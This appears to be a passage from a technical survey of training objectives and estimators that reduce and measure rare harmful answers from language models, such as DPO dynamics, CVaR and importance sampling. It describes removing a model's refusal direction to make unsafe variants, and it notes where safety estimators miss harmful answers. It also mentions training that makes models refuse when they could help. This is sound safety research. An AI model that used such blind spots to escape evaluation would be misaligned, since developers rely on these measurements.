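| Query risk | Gradient of risk | Gradient of log-risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
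| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.99999 |

With plain gradient descent at a fixed small step size, lowering the risk from 0.01 to 0.001 takes nearly 400 times as long when training minimizes the risk itself as when it minimizes log-risk. Lowering it from 0.001 to 0.0001 takes nearly 4,000 times as long as with log-risk. With log-risk, each tenfold reduction takes about the same time.

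The gradient of log-risk also has a simple interpretation:

$$\nabla_\theta\log R(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,y\text{ is harmful}\big].$$

To minimize log-risk, a developer would sample answers from the model, keep the harmful ones, and lower the log-probability of each. At a risk of 0.001, however, finding one harmful answer takes 1,000 samples on average. Log-risk keeps the gradient large but doesn't make harmful answers easier to find.

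A tenfold reduction in risk also lowers log-risk by the same amount whatever the starting risk. In a million requests, lowering the risk from 0.5 to 0.05 prevents 450,000 harmful answers, whereas lowering it from one in a million to one in ten million prevents about one. A developer could limit this effect by minimizing $\log(R+\epsilon)$, which behaves like log-risk when the risk is well above $\epsilon$ and like ordinary risk when it is well below.

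Even with a KL penalty, the exact optimum of an objective that minimizes log-risk would have no harmful answers. If a base model gives harmful answers 68.6% of the time, removing all of them adds at most 1.16 to the KL divergence, while log-risk falls without limit as their probability approaches zero. The optimum of the usual objective, by contrast, only divides the odds of harm by a fixed factor.

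*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a logarithm to keep average harm below a set limit, by taking the logarithm of the remaining margin. For a limit $\epsilon$ on query risk $R$, this would multiply the gradient of risk by a factor proportional to $1/(\epsilon-R)$. With a limit of 1%, $1/(\epsilon-R)$ is 1,000 at a risk of 0.9% but only about 100 at a risk of 0.001%. The method therefore reduces risk most strongly near the limit and adds little pressure against harm that is already rare. In a synthetic problem and a language-model task, it stayed within the limit throughout training. A standard method repeatedly crossed the limit but came closer to the best possible reward.

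### When preference training raises the wrong answer

Preference data can include rejected answers that are harmful and that the model would rarely write itself. DPO lowers the log-probability of such an answer relative to the chosen one, an update that resembles the log-risk gradient. But the model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so changing the probability of one also changes the others.

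Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this gradient entanglement. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected answer. After one small DPO update, the log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\Delta\log P(y_c)\approx K\big(\|g_c\|^2-\langle g_c,g_r\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta\log P(y_r)\approx K\big(\langle g_c,g_r\rangle-\|g_r\|^2\big),$$

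where $K$ is a positive number and the inner product $\langle g_c,g_r\rangle$ is large when the gradients are large and point in similar directions. The table gives three invented cases in which the inner product is 1.5 and the chosen answer is a refusal.

| Squared length of the refusal's gradient | Squared length of the harmful answer's gradient | Change in the refusal | Change in the harmful answer |
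|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | +2.5$K$ | −2.5$K$ |
| 1 | 4 | −0.5$K$ | −2.5$K$ |
| 4 | 1 | +2.5$K$ | +0.5$K$ |

The gap widens in every case, so the DPO loss falls even in the last one, where the harmful answer becomes more likely. When Yuan and colleagues trained models on pairs of summaries, the log-probabilities of both answers rose overall in one run and fell in another. It was common for both to fall because the rejected answer often had the larger gradient. They also show, in simplified settings, that the inner product of the two answers' gradients grows as the answers share more tokens.

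When a harmful answer is rare, its probability and the refusal's seem more likely to fall together than to rise together. A safety-trained model already assigns refusals high probability, so their gradients are small, while those of an unlikely harmful answer are large. The harmful answer's probability is more likely to rise early in training, when the model still assigns refusals low probability.

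The same calculation applies to answers outside the pair. An answer with gradient $g'$ changes by about $K\langle g',\,g_c-g_r\rangle$, so it becomes likelier if an update toward the refusal raises its probability more than an update away from the harmful answer lowers it. A harmful paraphrase would probably become less likely along with the rejected answer. An answer that apologizes and then gives the instructions anyway might become likelier, because it shares its opening with the refusal. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) also analyzes how probability flows to a third answer, and finds that the flow depends on the answers' initial probabilities and the similarity of their gradients.

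Later work tries to separate the two answers. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) derives how much weight each answer needs for the chosen one to rise while the rejected one falls. If $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the gradients and is positive, the ratio of the chosen answer's weight $d_c$ to the rejected answer's weight $d_r$ must satisfy

$$\rho\,\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_c\|}\;\le\;\frac{d_c}{d_r}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_c\|}.$$

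DPO always gives the refusal and the harmful answer equal weight, a ratio of 1. In the second row of the table, the ratio would have to be between 1.5 and 2.7, so giving the refusal twice the weight of the harmful answer would make the refusal more likely. In the third row, the ratio would have to be between 0.38 and 0.67, so the refusal should get less weight than the harmful answer. These ranges don't overlap, so no fixed ratio works for both rows.

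*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) leaves the most common tokens out of the score. This made the two gradients less similar at every checkpoint measured, though the paper does not present it as a general solution to entanglement.

### The squeezing effect

Training a model to make an already unlikely answer even less likely causes a different problem, which Ren and Sutherland named the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2025). They use it to explain why running DPO for too long on answers the model didn't generate makes even the desired answers less likely.

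The effect comes from the softmax function. When training lowers the log-probability of one option, that option's raw score falls in proportion to one minus its probability. Every other score rises in proportion to its probability, so the likeliest option gains the most. The table shows one large update (step size 1) that penalizes only the harmful option.

| Option | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
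| Usual refusal | 0.900 | 0.955 |
| Different refusal | 0.070 | 0.032 |
| Safe partial help | 0.029 | 0.013 |
| Harmful answer | 0.001 | 0.0002 |

The probability of the harmful answer fell by less than 0.001, while that of the usual refusal rose by 0.055. Nearly all of that increase came from the other two safe options. The model became safer in this case, but also more likely to refuse when it could have helped.

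The result is worse if the most likely answer is harmful. Suppose a model gives one harmful answer with probability 0.6, a refusal with probability 0.3 and a second harmful answer with probability 0.1. The same update against the second harmful answer changes these probabilities to 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03. The total probability of a harmful answer rises from 0.70 to 0.74, even though the update targeted only a harmful answer.

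DPO partly prevents this by also pushing up the chosen answer. At the first token where the two answers differ, both pushes act on the same distribution, and their effects on the raw scores of all other tokens cancel out. After that token, the answers have different beginnings, so only the downward push acts on the rest of the harmful answer. Pushing down an unlikely token there moves probability to the most likely continuation, which may well be harmful too after a harmful start. DPO could therefore make harmful beginnings rare but still leave a high risk of harmful text after such a beginning.

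*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis and predicts that a model's whole distribution will become more peaked as squeezing affects more tokens. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) measured this in an image-captioning model. Ordinary DPO often put more than 80% of the probability on the most likely token. A variant that gives less weight to rejected answers that already have low probability kept that figure at around 50% to 60%.

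*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) similarly weakens the push against a rejected answer once its probability is very low. It also reproduces the squeezing effect in a simple classifier, so the cause is not specific to DPO or language models. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to directions where the loss curves sharply, and reduces it by favoring flatter regions during training.

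Weakening the push protects the other answers, but it is the opposite of what log-risk would do. The gate may stop pushing down a harmful answer that has a probability of one in 10,000. That makes sense for ordinary preferences, where such a rare answer hardly matters, but not for instructions that could kill many people. For those, it would be safer to keep the downward push and add a matching push toward a refusal after the same beginning, as recovery training does. Both pushes would then act on the same distribution at the point where the harmful text and the refusal diverge.

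### Training on the worst answers

Risk-averse RLHF gives the most weight to the worst answers it samples. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) sample a batch of answers to many prompts and rank them by reward. They train on the full batch at first and gradually narrow it to the lowest-scoring answers, so that the model also learns from good ones.

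They tested the method on GPT-2 and GPT-J, two early open models, mainly by having them complete movie reviews positively or continue toxic text harmlessly. On the most negative review openings, the method raised GPT-2's average sentiment score from −1.16 with ordinary RLHF to −0.44, and GPT-J's from −1.51 to −1.11. GPT-2's text became slightly less fluent. The method ranks answers across the whole batch, so the ones it selects are mostly replies to difficult prompts. It therefore improves results on the worst prompts, which is different from removing rare harmful answers to an ordinary harmful request.

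Liu and colleagues define the tail separately for each prompt. Their model takes $\alpha$ as an input, so the user can choose how cautious it is without retraining it. They trained Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model, at five values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested it at values in between. The table shows its average safety scores on a test of harmful answers. Another model rated the answers, and higher scores are safer. The middle two rows show models trained with Chaudhary and colleagues' method at a single value of $\alpha$.

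| Model | Worst 20% of answers | Worst 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Trained on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Trained on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Adjustable $\alpha$ | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The two single-value models scored similarly on the worst 80% of answers but differed by nearly three points on the worst 20%. The model trained on something close to the average therefore had a much worse tail, which barely showed in the broader score. The adjustable model did well on both measures.

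The worst 10% of answers is a much broader group than one answer in 1,000. A developer could use CVaR to train on only the worst 0.1% of answers to a prompt, but would need about 1,000 samples to get a single example, because CVaR doesn't make those answers more likely to be sampled.

One way to find unlikely harmful answers is the diverse sampler from Hajra and colleagues, which favors answers that differ in meaning. They ran a round of reinforcement learning with the harmful answers it found as negative examples and the model's own refusals as positive ones. For comparison, they trained copies of the model on harmful answers from plain sampling and from diverse beam search, which searches for several likely answers at once and penalizes overlap between them. They then drew 64 ordinary samples per request from each model.

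| Source of the harmful training answers | Requests with a harmful answer in 64 samples |
|---|---|
| No further training | 75% |
| Diverse beam search | 41% |
| Plain sampling | 36% |
| Diverse sampler | 24% |

The final rate was 24%, which is 33% lower than the 36% with plain sampling and 41% lower than the rate with diverse beam search. These percentages compare the final rates rather than how much each method reduced the rate, although the abstract calls them "greater reductions". The experiment covered one model, and if it used 100 requests like the paper's other tests, the difference between 24% and 36% is only 12 requests.

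The sampler may also have helped by finding harmful answers to more requests, as well as finding more varied answers. For Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, it found a harmful answer to 97% of requests, compared with 88% for diverse beam search and 75% for plain sampling. But diverse beam search gave a weaker training result than plain sampling, despite finding harmful answers to more requests. Its answers often differed only in wording, which supports the view that variety matters. A test with 1,024 samples would show whether the training also reduced harmful answers too rare to appear in 64 samples.

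### Replacing the KL penalty

Some researchers instead change the penalty that keeps a trained model close to its starting point. The Rényi divergence of order $a$, for $a>1$, is

$$D_a(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{a-1}\log\sum_y P(y)^a\,Q(y)^{1-a}.$$

The Rényi divergence of order $a$ approaches the KL divergence as $a$ approaches 1, and never decreases as $a$ grows. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study reward models that occasionally give enormous scores by mistake. Under a KL penalty, a model can earn a very high average reward by giving a few of these overrated answers slightly more often. The researchers prove that a Rényi penalty limits this gain. In experiments with artificial extreme rewards and with attacks on the reward model, Rényi penalties of higher order kept the reward closer to a more trustworthy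 score than the KL penalty did.

Suppose training raises the probability of a strange answer from one in a million to one in 1,000. The KL divergence for this change is about 0.006, while the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 0.69, more than 100 times as large. If a reward model gives a rare harmful answer too high a score, a Rényi penalty could stop training from making that answer more common.

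Using the order-2 divergence does little to make an existing harmful answer rarer. If the starting model gives a harmful answer half the time and training lowers that to 1%, the divergence is 0.673. Lowering it another hundredfold, to 0.01%, raises the divergence only to 0.693. KL also changes little over this range. The "tail" in the paper's title is the tail of the reward scores, not of the answers.

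### Lowering the entropy

Scholten and colleagues tried to make a model's answers vary less on topics it should have forgotten. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and it is zero when one option has all the probability. Scholten and colleagues added the average entropy of the next-token distributions to an existing unlearning loss:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\mathrm{unlearn}}(\theta)+\lambda_f\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{forget}}\big[\bar H_\theta(x,y)\big]+\lambda_r\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{retain}}\big[\bar H_\theta(x,y)\big].$$

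The weight $\lambda_f$ is positive, which concentrates the output distribution when the model answers questions about the forgotten material, while $\lambda_r$ is slightly negative, which preserves variety elsewhere. The method also switches to greedy decoding whenever the model's average confidence in its most likely tokens exceeds a threshold. After entropy training, this happens mostly on the forgotten topics.

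The test used Phi-1.5, a small model trained to forget facts about fictional authors. As $\lambda_f$ increased, the variation in how much of this information the sampled answers leaked approached zero, while the model's general usefulness hardly changed. On two sets of questions outside the training data, the negative weight kept answers at least as varied as those of a model trained without the entropy terms.

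The method has an advantage over sampled rewards because it computes entropy from all the next-token probabilities, so an unlikely token contributes even if sampling never draws it. At Model A's first token, the entropy gradient is nearly eight times the risk gradient. The entropy gradient still shrinks as a token becomes less likely, but more slowly than the risk gradient does.

However, entropy doesn't distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones. If a compliant start has more than half the probability, lowering the entropy makes it even likelier, so the method would be risky on prompts where the model usually complies. It relies on the unlearning loss to make the likeliest answer safe first, and then deliberately concentrates probability on that answer, which the squeezing effect does unintentionally. Scholten and colleagues tested the training only on unlearning. For harmful requests,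 they measured existing models without training them.

### What each objective covers

None of the methods in the table, including the recovery methods, trains on a range of prompts, temperatures, decoding methods and prefixes together. In principle, a developer could combine these by using a diverse sampler to find harmful answers, cutting the answers off at different points to make prefixes, and training the model to refuse from each prefix at several temperatures.

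| Objective | What it averages over | Where the model gets a signal | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | Prompts and the model's own samples | Beginnings that the model often writes | Rare harmful answers remain in many trained models |
| DPO | Fixed pairs of answers | Tokens of the two written answers | Yuan and colleagues found that both answers can rise or fall together |
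| Recovery examples | Harmful beginnings of up to 100 tokens | The refusal after each beginning | Prefills, decoding settings and adversarial text |
| Worst of 32 positions | Harmful requests, with the worst insertion point for each | The refusal after the inserted text | Prefills, insertions and jailbreak prompts |
| Young's recovery penalty | Harmful beginnings from outside the model | Recovery tokens at every position, with less weight later | Theory only |
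| Log-risk | The model's own harmful answers | Every harmful answer, if sampling finds it | Only the calculations above |
| Log barrier | Average harm within a set limit | Sampled answers, with the strongest push near the limit | Chen and colleagues tested a synthetic problem and one language-model task |
| Risk-averse RLHF | The worst answers in a batch | Mostly replies to difficult prompts | Chaudhary and colleagues tested sentiment and toxicity in GPT-2 and GPT-J |
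| CVaR with adjustable $\alpha$ | The worst 10% to 90% of answers to each prompt | Low-scoring sampled answers | Liu and colleagues tested harm, sentiment and toxicity, mainly in a very small model |
| Diverse failures | Harmful answers that differ in meaning | Harmful answers that the sampler finds | Hajra and colleagues tested one model with 64 samples per request |
| Rényi penalty | Prompts and the model's own samples | The same beginnings as in ordinary RLHF | Extreme rewards and attacks on the reward model |
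| Entropy loss | Questions to forget and questions to retain | All next-token probabilities along the training answers | Scholten and colleagues tested unlearning only |

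## Estimating the probability of a rare harmful answer

To find out whether any of these objectives has made harmful answers rarer, a developer has to measure very small probabilities. Counting harmful answers among ordinary samples works for common failures, but as failures get rarer, the number of samples needed quickly becomes impractical.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a tester draws $n$ answers to one prompt and finds none harmful. If the query risk is $r$, the chance of this result is $(1-r)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the risk at which that chance falls to 5%:

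$$(1-r)^n=0.05,\qquad r=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If 100 sampled answers are all harmless, the risk of a harmful answer could still be about 3%. Ruling out a risk above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless samples. A large service may need a risk below three in 100 billion, and confirming that for a single prompt would take about 100 billion harmless samples.

If some answers are harmful, their share estimates the risk, with a standard error relative to the true value of

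$$\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{rn}}.$$

For the imaginary Model A, whose query risk is 0.0009, 500 samples give a standard error of about 150% of the true risk. In 64% of such tests, no harmful answer appears, so the estimate is zero. A single harmful answer gives an estimate of 0.002, more than twice the true risk. Reducing the standard error to 10% takes about 110,000 samples.

### Sampling from a less safe variant

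Importance sampling draws answers from a second model that gives harmful ones more often, then corrects for the difference. If $Q$ is the second model's output distribution, then

$$R(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\big[w(y)\,h(x,y)\big],\qquad w(y)=\frac{P(y\mid x)}{Q(y\mid x)}.$$

The formula works because multiplying $Q(y\mid x)$ by the weight $w(y)$ gives $P(y\mid x)$, so the expectation equals the original sum over harmful answers. The tester draws $n$ answers from $Q$, adds up the weights of the harmful ones and divides by $n$. The weights are exact because the tester can compute the probability of any text under both models. The method requires $Q$ to give a positive probability to every harmful answer that $P$ could produce.

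A variant of Model A starts to comply half the time instead of once in 1,000, but is otherwise identical. About 225 of 500 samples from the variant are harmful. Each harmful sample has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 225 × 0.002/500 = 0.0009, which is the correct risk for Model A. The standard error is about 5% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 450,000 answers to be as precise.

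Real models show much smaller gains because the weights vary. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the squared relative error into two parts:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat R)}{R^2}=\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-s}{s}+\frac{\chi^2}{s}\right].$$

Here $s$ is the share of the variant's answers that are harmful, and $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly the variant raises the probabilities of different harmful answers. In the example, $s$ is 0.45 and $\chi^2$ is zero, because the variant makes every harmful answer 500 times more likely. If $\chi^2$ were 10, the standard error would be 22% instead of 5%.

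Long answers make it hard to keep the weights similar because each weight is a product over all the tokens. If the variant gives each token of a 200-token answer 1.05 times the probability that the original model does, the answer's weight shrinks by a factor of about 17,000. The ideal $Q$ would be the original model's distribution restricted to harmful answers. Every weight would then equal the query risk and the error would be zero, but sampling from that distribution requires having already found the harmful answers.

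### An estimator for harmful requests

Angell and colleagues built an estimator of this kind to measure risks like those they had found by repeated sampling. They made the less safe variant by weakening the original model's internal signal for refusal. Weakening it further produces more harmful answers but also makes the weights more uneven, so they use two techniques to keep the variant close to the original.

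The first is mixing, which averages the two models' next-token probabilities at every step. An equal mixture keeps each token's weight below 2, but the product of these weights over 200 tokens can still be enormous. Picking one of the two models at random to write each whole answer would cap the answer's total weight at 2.

In the other technique, switching, the variant writes the first few tokens and the original model writes the rest, so only those first tokens affect the weight. Switching suits a model like A, which is dangerous once it has started to comply. It would help little with Model B, whose compliant starts turn harmful only 2% of the time. Even if the variant always complied, the harmful share would rise only from 0.9% to 2%.

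The researchers choose the strength of the change, the mixture and the switching point together. They sample answers to a tenth of the requests from variants with random settings, then pick the setting that gives the highest probability to the harmful answers they found, counting each answer by its weight. They use that setting for every request.

On the StrongREJECT requests, estimates from 1,000 samples of the variant mostly matched estimates from 10,000 plain samples of the original across five models. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate risks of around one in 10,000. For flattery and made-up facts, tested on 20 harmless prompts each, it was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size and helped most when the behavior was rare.

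The test can't confirm estimates much below one in 10,000, since that is the smallest non-zero share that 10,000 samples can give. For one request, the researchers estimated Phi-4's risk at five in a trillion, which no practical amount of plain sampling could check. They also left out requests with no harmful answer in the 10,000 plain samples. A request with a true risk of one in 100,000 would have about a 10% chance of being included. If it were included, its reference value would be at least ten times too high, so an accurate estimate would look like a serious underestimate.

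Estimators also cannot measure a risk much smaller than the rate at which the judge wrongly flags safe answers.

Yang and colleagues point out that choosing the variant this way already requires some harmful samples. They instead train the variant to make the rare event more likely, using a related quantity that changes smoothly even when the event never occurs. A penalty on the KL divergence from the original model keeps the weights from becoming too uneven.

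The method was tested mainly on whether a particular token (a word or word piece) appears in a text. The model's next-token probabilities give an accurate reference value for the probability of this event, even if no sample contains the token. The reference value is calculated by adding up, for each text, the probability that the token comes next at each position until it first appears, then averaging these sums over many texts. For events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting training. But the models were small (GPT-2 and a Gemma model with 2.6 billion parameters), and there is no such formula for the probability of a harmful answer.

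### Extrapolating from a less safe model

In 2026 Pernice and Aranguri used a less safe variant differently. They blend the two models' raw scores for each possible next token:

$$u_i(b)=b\,u_i^{\text{original}}+(1-b)\,u_i^{\text{variant}}.$$

Setting $b=1$ gives the original model. They measure the rate of harmful answers at values of $b$ where it is below 50% but still easy to observe, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extend the line to $b=1$, without using any weights.

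The method assumes that the logarithm of the rate falls in a straight line. This is nearly true between the variant that complies half the time and Model A, because a single token decides the outcome. The harmful rate would be 2.76% halfway from the variant to Model A and 0.50% three-quarters of the way. A line through these two points predicts 0.092% for Model A, whose true risk is 0.09%. For real models, Pernice and Aranguri found the pattern empirically and warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

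Their test used Qwen 3 4B and a version of it with the refusal direction removed. They started with 200 HarmBench requests, kept those that produced no harmful answer in 100 samples, and split these into two groups by whether 100,000 samples contained any. The method separated the two groups as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many answers.

That result concerns sorting requests, and a method could sort them perfectly even if all its estimates were ten times too high. The method also beat importance sampling, but only a basic version that drew every token from the unsafe variant, without the mixing, switching or selection that Angell and colleagues use. The 30-fold saving therefore isn't directly comparable with their 10- to 20-fold saving.

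### Splitting promising answers

Multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into several more common ones. If $F_1,\dots,F_m$ are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, then

$$\Pr(F_m)=\Pr(F_1)\prod_{k=2}^{m}\Pr(F_k\mid F_{k-1}).$$

Suppose an answer becomes harmful only after three unlikely turns, each with a probability of 0.1. Of 1,000 partial answers, about 100 take the first turn. The tester copies these until there are 500 and lets the model continue each copy separately. About 50 take the second turn, and the tester repeats the process for the third. Multiplying the shares of answers that took each turn gives an estimate of the true risk, 0.001, with a relative error of about 21%, compared with about 100% for 1,000 plain samples.

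The method needs a score that rises as an answer approaches harm. Researchers have mostly applied it to questions other than query risk. For example, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice. It applies splitting to the model's internal activations instead of its text. The models had only one, two or four layers, but the test covered probabilities down to one in a billion, with reference values from more than four billion random inputs.

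Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) also vary the prompt in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They draw artificial prompts from a fixed distribution and decode greedily. They estimated how often ten open models produced extremely long or repetitive answers, and tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for long ones. Their method needs no access to the model's parameters and in some cases used as few as 200 evaluations. But Model A always refuses under greedy decoding, so a method like this would never find Model A's rare harmful answers.

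In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate the share of successful jailbreaks among a mix of ordinary and adversarial users. They learn a score from labeled examples of the internal activations of Llama Guard, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Their estimates were within 2.6% of the reference values on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%.

They also prove a bound that holds even if the tester stops early. If each step's estimate is not too high on average, the running estimate has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20 times the true probability. This limits overestimates of the risk, but safety testers usually worry more about underestimates.

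Weighted ensembles apply the idea of splitting to answers. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) let the original model write many answers at once and pause them at regular intervals. At each pause, they group similar partial answers and give every group about the same number of copies. The copies share the group's total weight, so a rare group gets many copies with little weight each. The estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers at the end. It is right on average whatever the grouping, but it is precise only if the groups separate answers likely to turn harmful from the rest. The researchers first group answers by the model's internal activations, then by the harm score once there is enough text for the score to be informative.

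Neither kind of splitting helps much with Model A. In a run of 1,000 answers, on average one starts compliantly. A weighted ensemble could make 500 copies of that answer, each with a weight of 0.000002, and the 450 that become harmful would give the correct estimate of 0.0009. But 37% of runs would have no compliant start and estimate the risk as zero, and 26% would have two or more and estimate it as at least about twice its true value. Copying helps with unlikely turns later in the answer, but not with an unlikely first token. Splitting should therefore work better for models whose safety training affects tokens well into the answer, while an estimator that switches after a few tokens works better for models whose training affects mainly the first few.

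The reported gains are modest. In one test, TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, had about a one in 80,000 chance of producing toxic text when continuing a story. The best grouping was about twice as efficient as plain sampling, but grouping by harm score alone was 0.38 times as efficient.

The researchers also tested Llama-3.1-8B on StrongREJECT requests, with 1,024 samples per run. These are three of the results:

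| Request category | Reference risk | Weighted ensemble | Angell and colleagues' method | Harmful share of the latter's samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% | 1.79% | 2.34% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% | 2.13% | 1.88% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.57% | 0.39% |

The weighted ensemble came closer in all three categories, but the last column makes the comparison hard to trust. For disinformation and hate, the supposedly less safe variant gave harmful answers less often than the original model, so importance sampling could not help. These two risks are also high enough to measure by plain sampling. With 1,024 samples, plain sampling would have a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points for disinformation and 0.6 for hate, while the weighted ensemble's estimates varied by 0.5 and 0.8. The weighted ensemble had a clear advantage over plain sampling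 only for illegal goods.

### Rewriting one answer many times

Markov chain methods start from a complete answer and keep changing it. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, cut the answer at a random point and let the model write a new ending. They accept or reject the change by a rule that favors answers with higher scores. For a score $\phi$ and a strength $\lambda$, a long enough chain samples from

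$$P_\lambda(y\mid x)\propto P(y\mid x)\,e^{\lambda\phi(y)}.$$

This distribution has the same form as the exact optimum of the safety training objective, but it makes high-scoring answers more likely instead of less. The researchers run chains with the score applied at several strengths, then combine those samples with ones drawn without the score, using weights that undo the score's effect.

The method assumes that the chain runs long enough to reach all the important kinds of answer, and that the score changes gradually. A score that is 1 for harmful answers and 0 for all others can't guide the chain until it reaches a harmful answer by chance. Dorman and colleagues recommend using a smoother score in such cases.

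They tested the method on TinyStories-8M, with one main prompt and two scores, reading difficulty and the log-probability of the text. With about 400 million generated tokens, they could estimate probabilities several orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could with the same number of tokens. They discarded the start of each chain and all samples from strengths at which the chains disagreed too much. Even so, doubling the length of the chains changed some of the estimates for the rarest texts by nearly their full value, so those estimates are probably right only to within an order of magnitude. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities below about one in 100,000, it found none.

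### How to score an estimator

These tests measure accuracy in different ways, so their headline gains can't be ranked against each other.

| Test | Rarest risk with a reference value | Score | What the score can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | 1 in 10,000 | Average ratio to the reference, on a log scale | Requests with a reference risk of zero |
| Pernice and Aranguri | 1 in 100,000 | How well the estimates sort requests | Errors that affect all the estimates alike |
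| Liu and colleagues, story test | 1 in 80,000 | Error of the average over 40 runs | How far a single run can be off |
| Yang and colleagues | 1 in a billion | Error in orders of magnitude that 95% of runs stay within | The worst 5% of runs |

Yang and colleagues argue against squaring the relative error and averaging it over runs, a common way to measure the accuracy of these estimates. An estimate of zero scores an error of only 1, while one that is ten times too high scores 81 and one that is 100 times too high scores 9,801. With importance sampling, a few runs can produce huge overestimates, which sharply raise the average if the test happens to include them. A test that misses them makes the method look better than it is. Their own measure avoids this by ignoring the worst 5% of runs. By that measure, estimates from 128 samples of their trained GPT-2 variant were typically off by at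 most 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16, for events rarer than one in ten million.

Parulekar and Liu focus on the direction of the error. Their loss for a true risk $R$ and an estimate $\hat R$ is

$$B(R,\hat R)=\int_{R}^{\hat R}(t-R)\,(t+\epsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The small number $\epsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, where a logarithmic loss would be infinite. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. The table gives the loss for estimates that are off by a factor of ten, assuming $\epsilon$ is negligible and scaling the loss so that it doesn't depend on the true risk.

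| $\alpha$ | Ten times too high | Ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared error) | 40.5 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 6.7 |

The best method in the experiments depended on $\alpha$. With $\alpha=1.5$, multilevel splitting did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. With $\alpha=2$, an older method that tends to overestimate did better.

Underestimates are usually worse for a developer deciding whether to release a model, which favors the higher value of $\alpha$. But with $\alpha=2$, an estimate 2,200 times too high is penalized no more than one ten times too low, so a method could score well by always reporting a high probability. It would be more useful to report how often each method is too low by a factor of ten, how often it is too high by the same factor, and how often it returns zero.

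### Harmful answers the variant never writes

Importance sampling has a more serious problem when the less safe variant fails in different ways from the original model. Suppose Model A also has a 0.001 risk of giving a harmful answer after a refusing start, which brings the total risk for the query to 0.0019. The variant still complies half the time and has the same small risk after refusing. In 500 samples, it writes an average of about 225 harmful answers after compliant starts and 0.25 after refusing starts.

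In 78% of tests, none of the harmful answers starts with a refusal. The estimate is then about 0.0009, less than half the true risk, with an apparent standard error of 5%. Most of the other tests include one harmful answer that starts with a refusal. That answer has a weight of about 2, which adds 0.004 to the estimate and makes it more than twice the true risk. The estimates are correct on average, but almost every one is much too low or much too high.

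In the 78% of tests that miss some harmful answers, the tester would get no warning, because the 225 or so harmful answers that do appear all have the same weight, which normally indicates a reliable estimate. Yang and colleagues use the evenness of the weights to guide training, but they stress that it can't prove the variant covers all the harmful answers. The variant rarely writes the missing answers, which is why the test misses them and also why their weights are large.

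A real variant could easily have such gaps. Weakening refusal makes direct compliance more common, but it may barely raise the probability of harmful answers that arise in other ways, such as a refusal that drifts into instructions or a misreading of the request. It could even make some of these answers rarer. For example, a variant that has stopped apologizing would seldom write an apology followed by the instructions, though the original model might. Every such answer still has a positive probability, so the method's formal requirement holds, but a test with 500 samples would almost certainly miss an answer with a probability of one in a trillion.

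Liu and colleagues showed a related failure by changing the definition of harm after sampling. In another story test, they lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the true probability from 0.0044% to 0.029%. When they reused the old samples, Angell and colleagues' method estimated 0.012%, because it had tuned its variant to the most toxic texts. The best weighted ensembles were within 2% of the true value, because they sample from the original model and their samples still represent the newly included texts.

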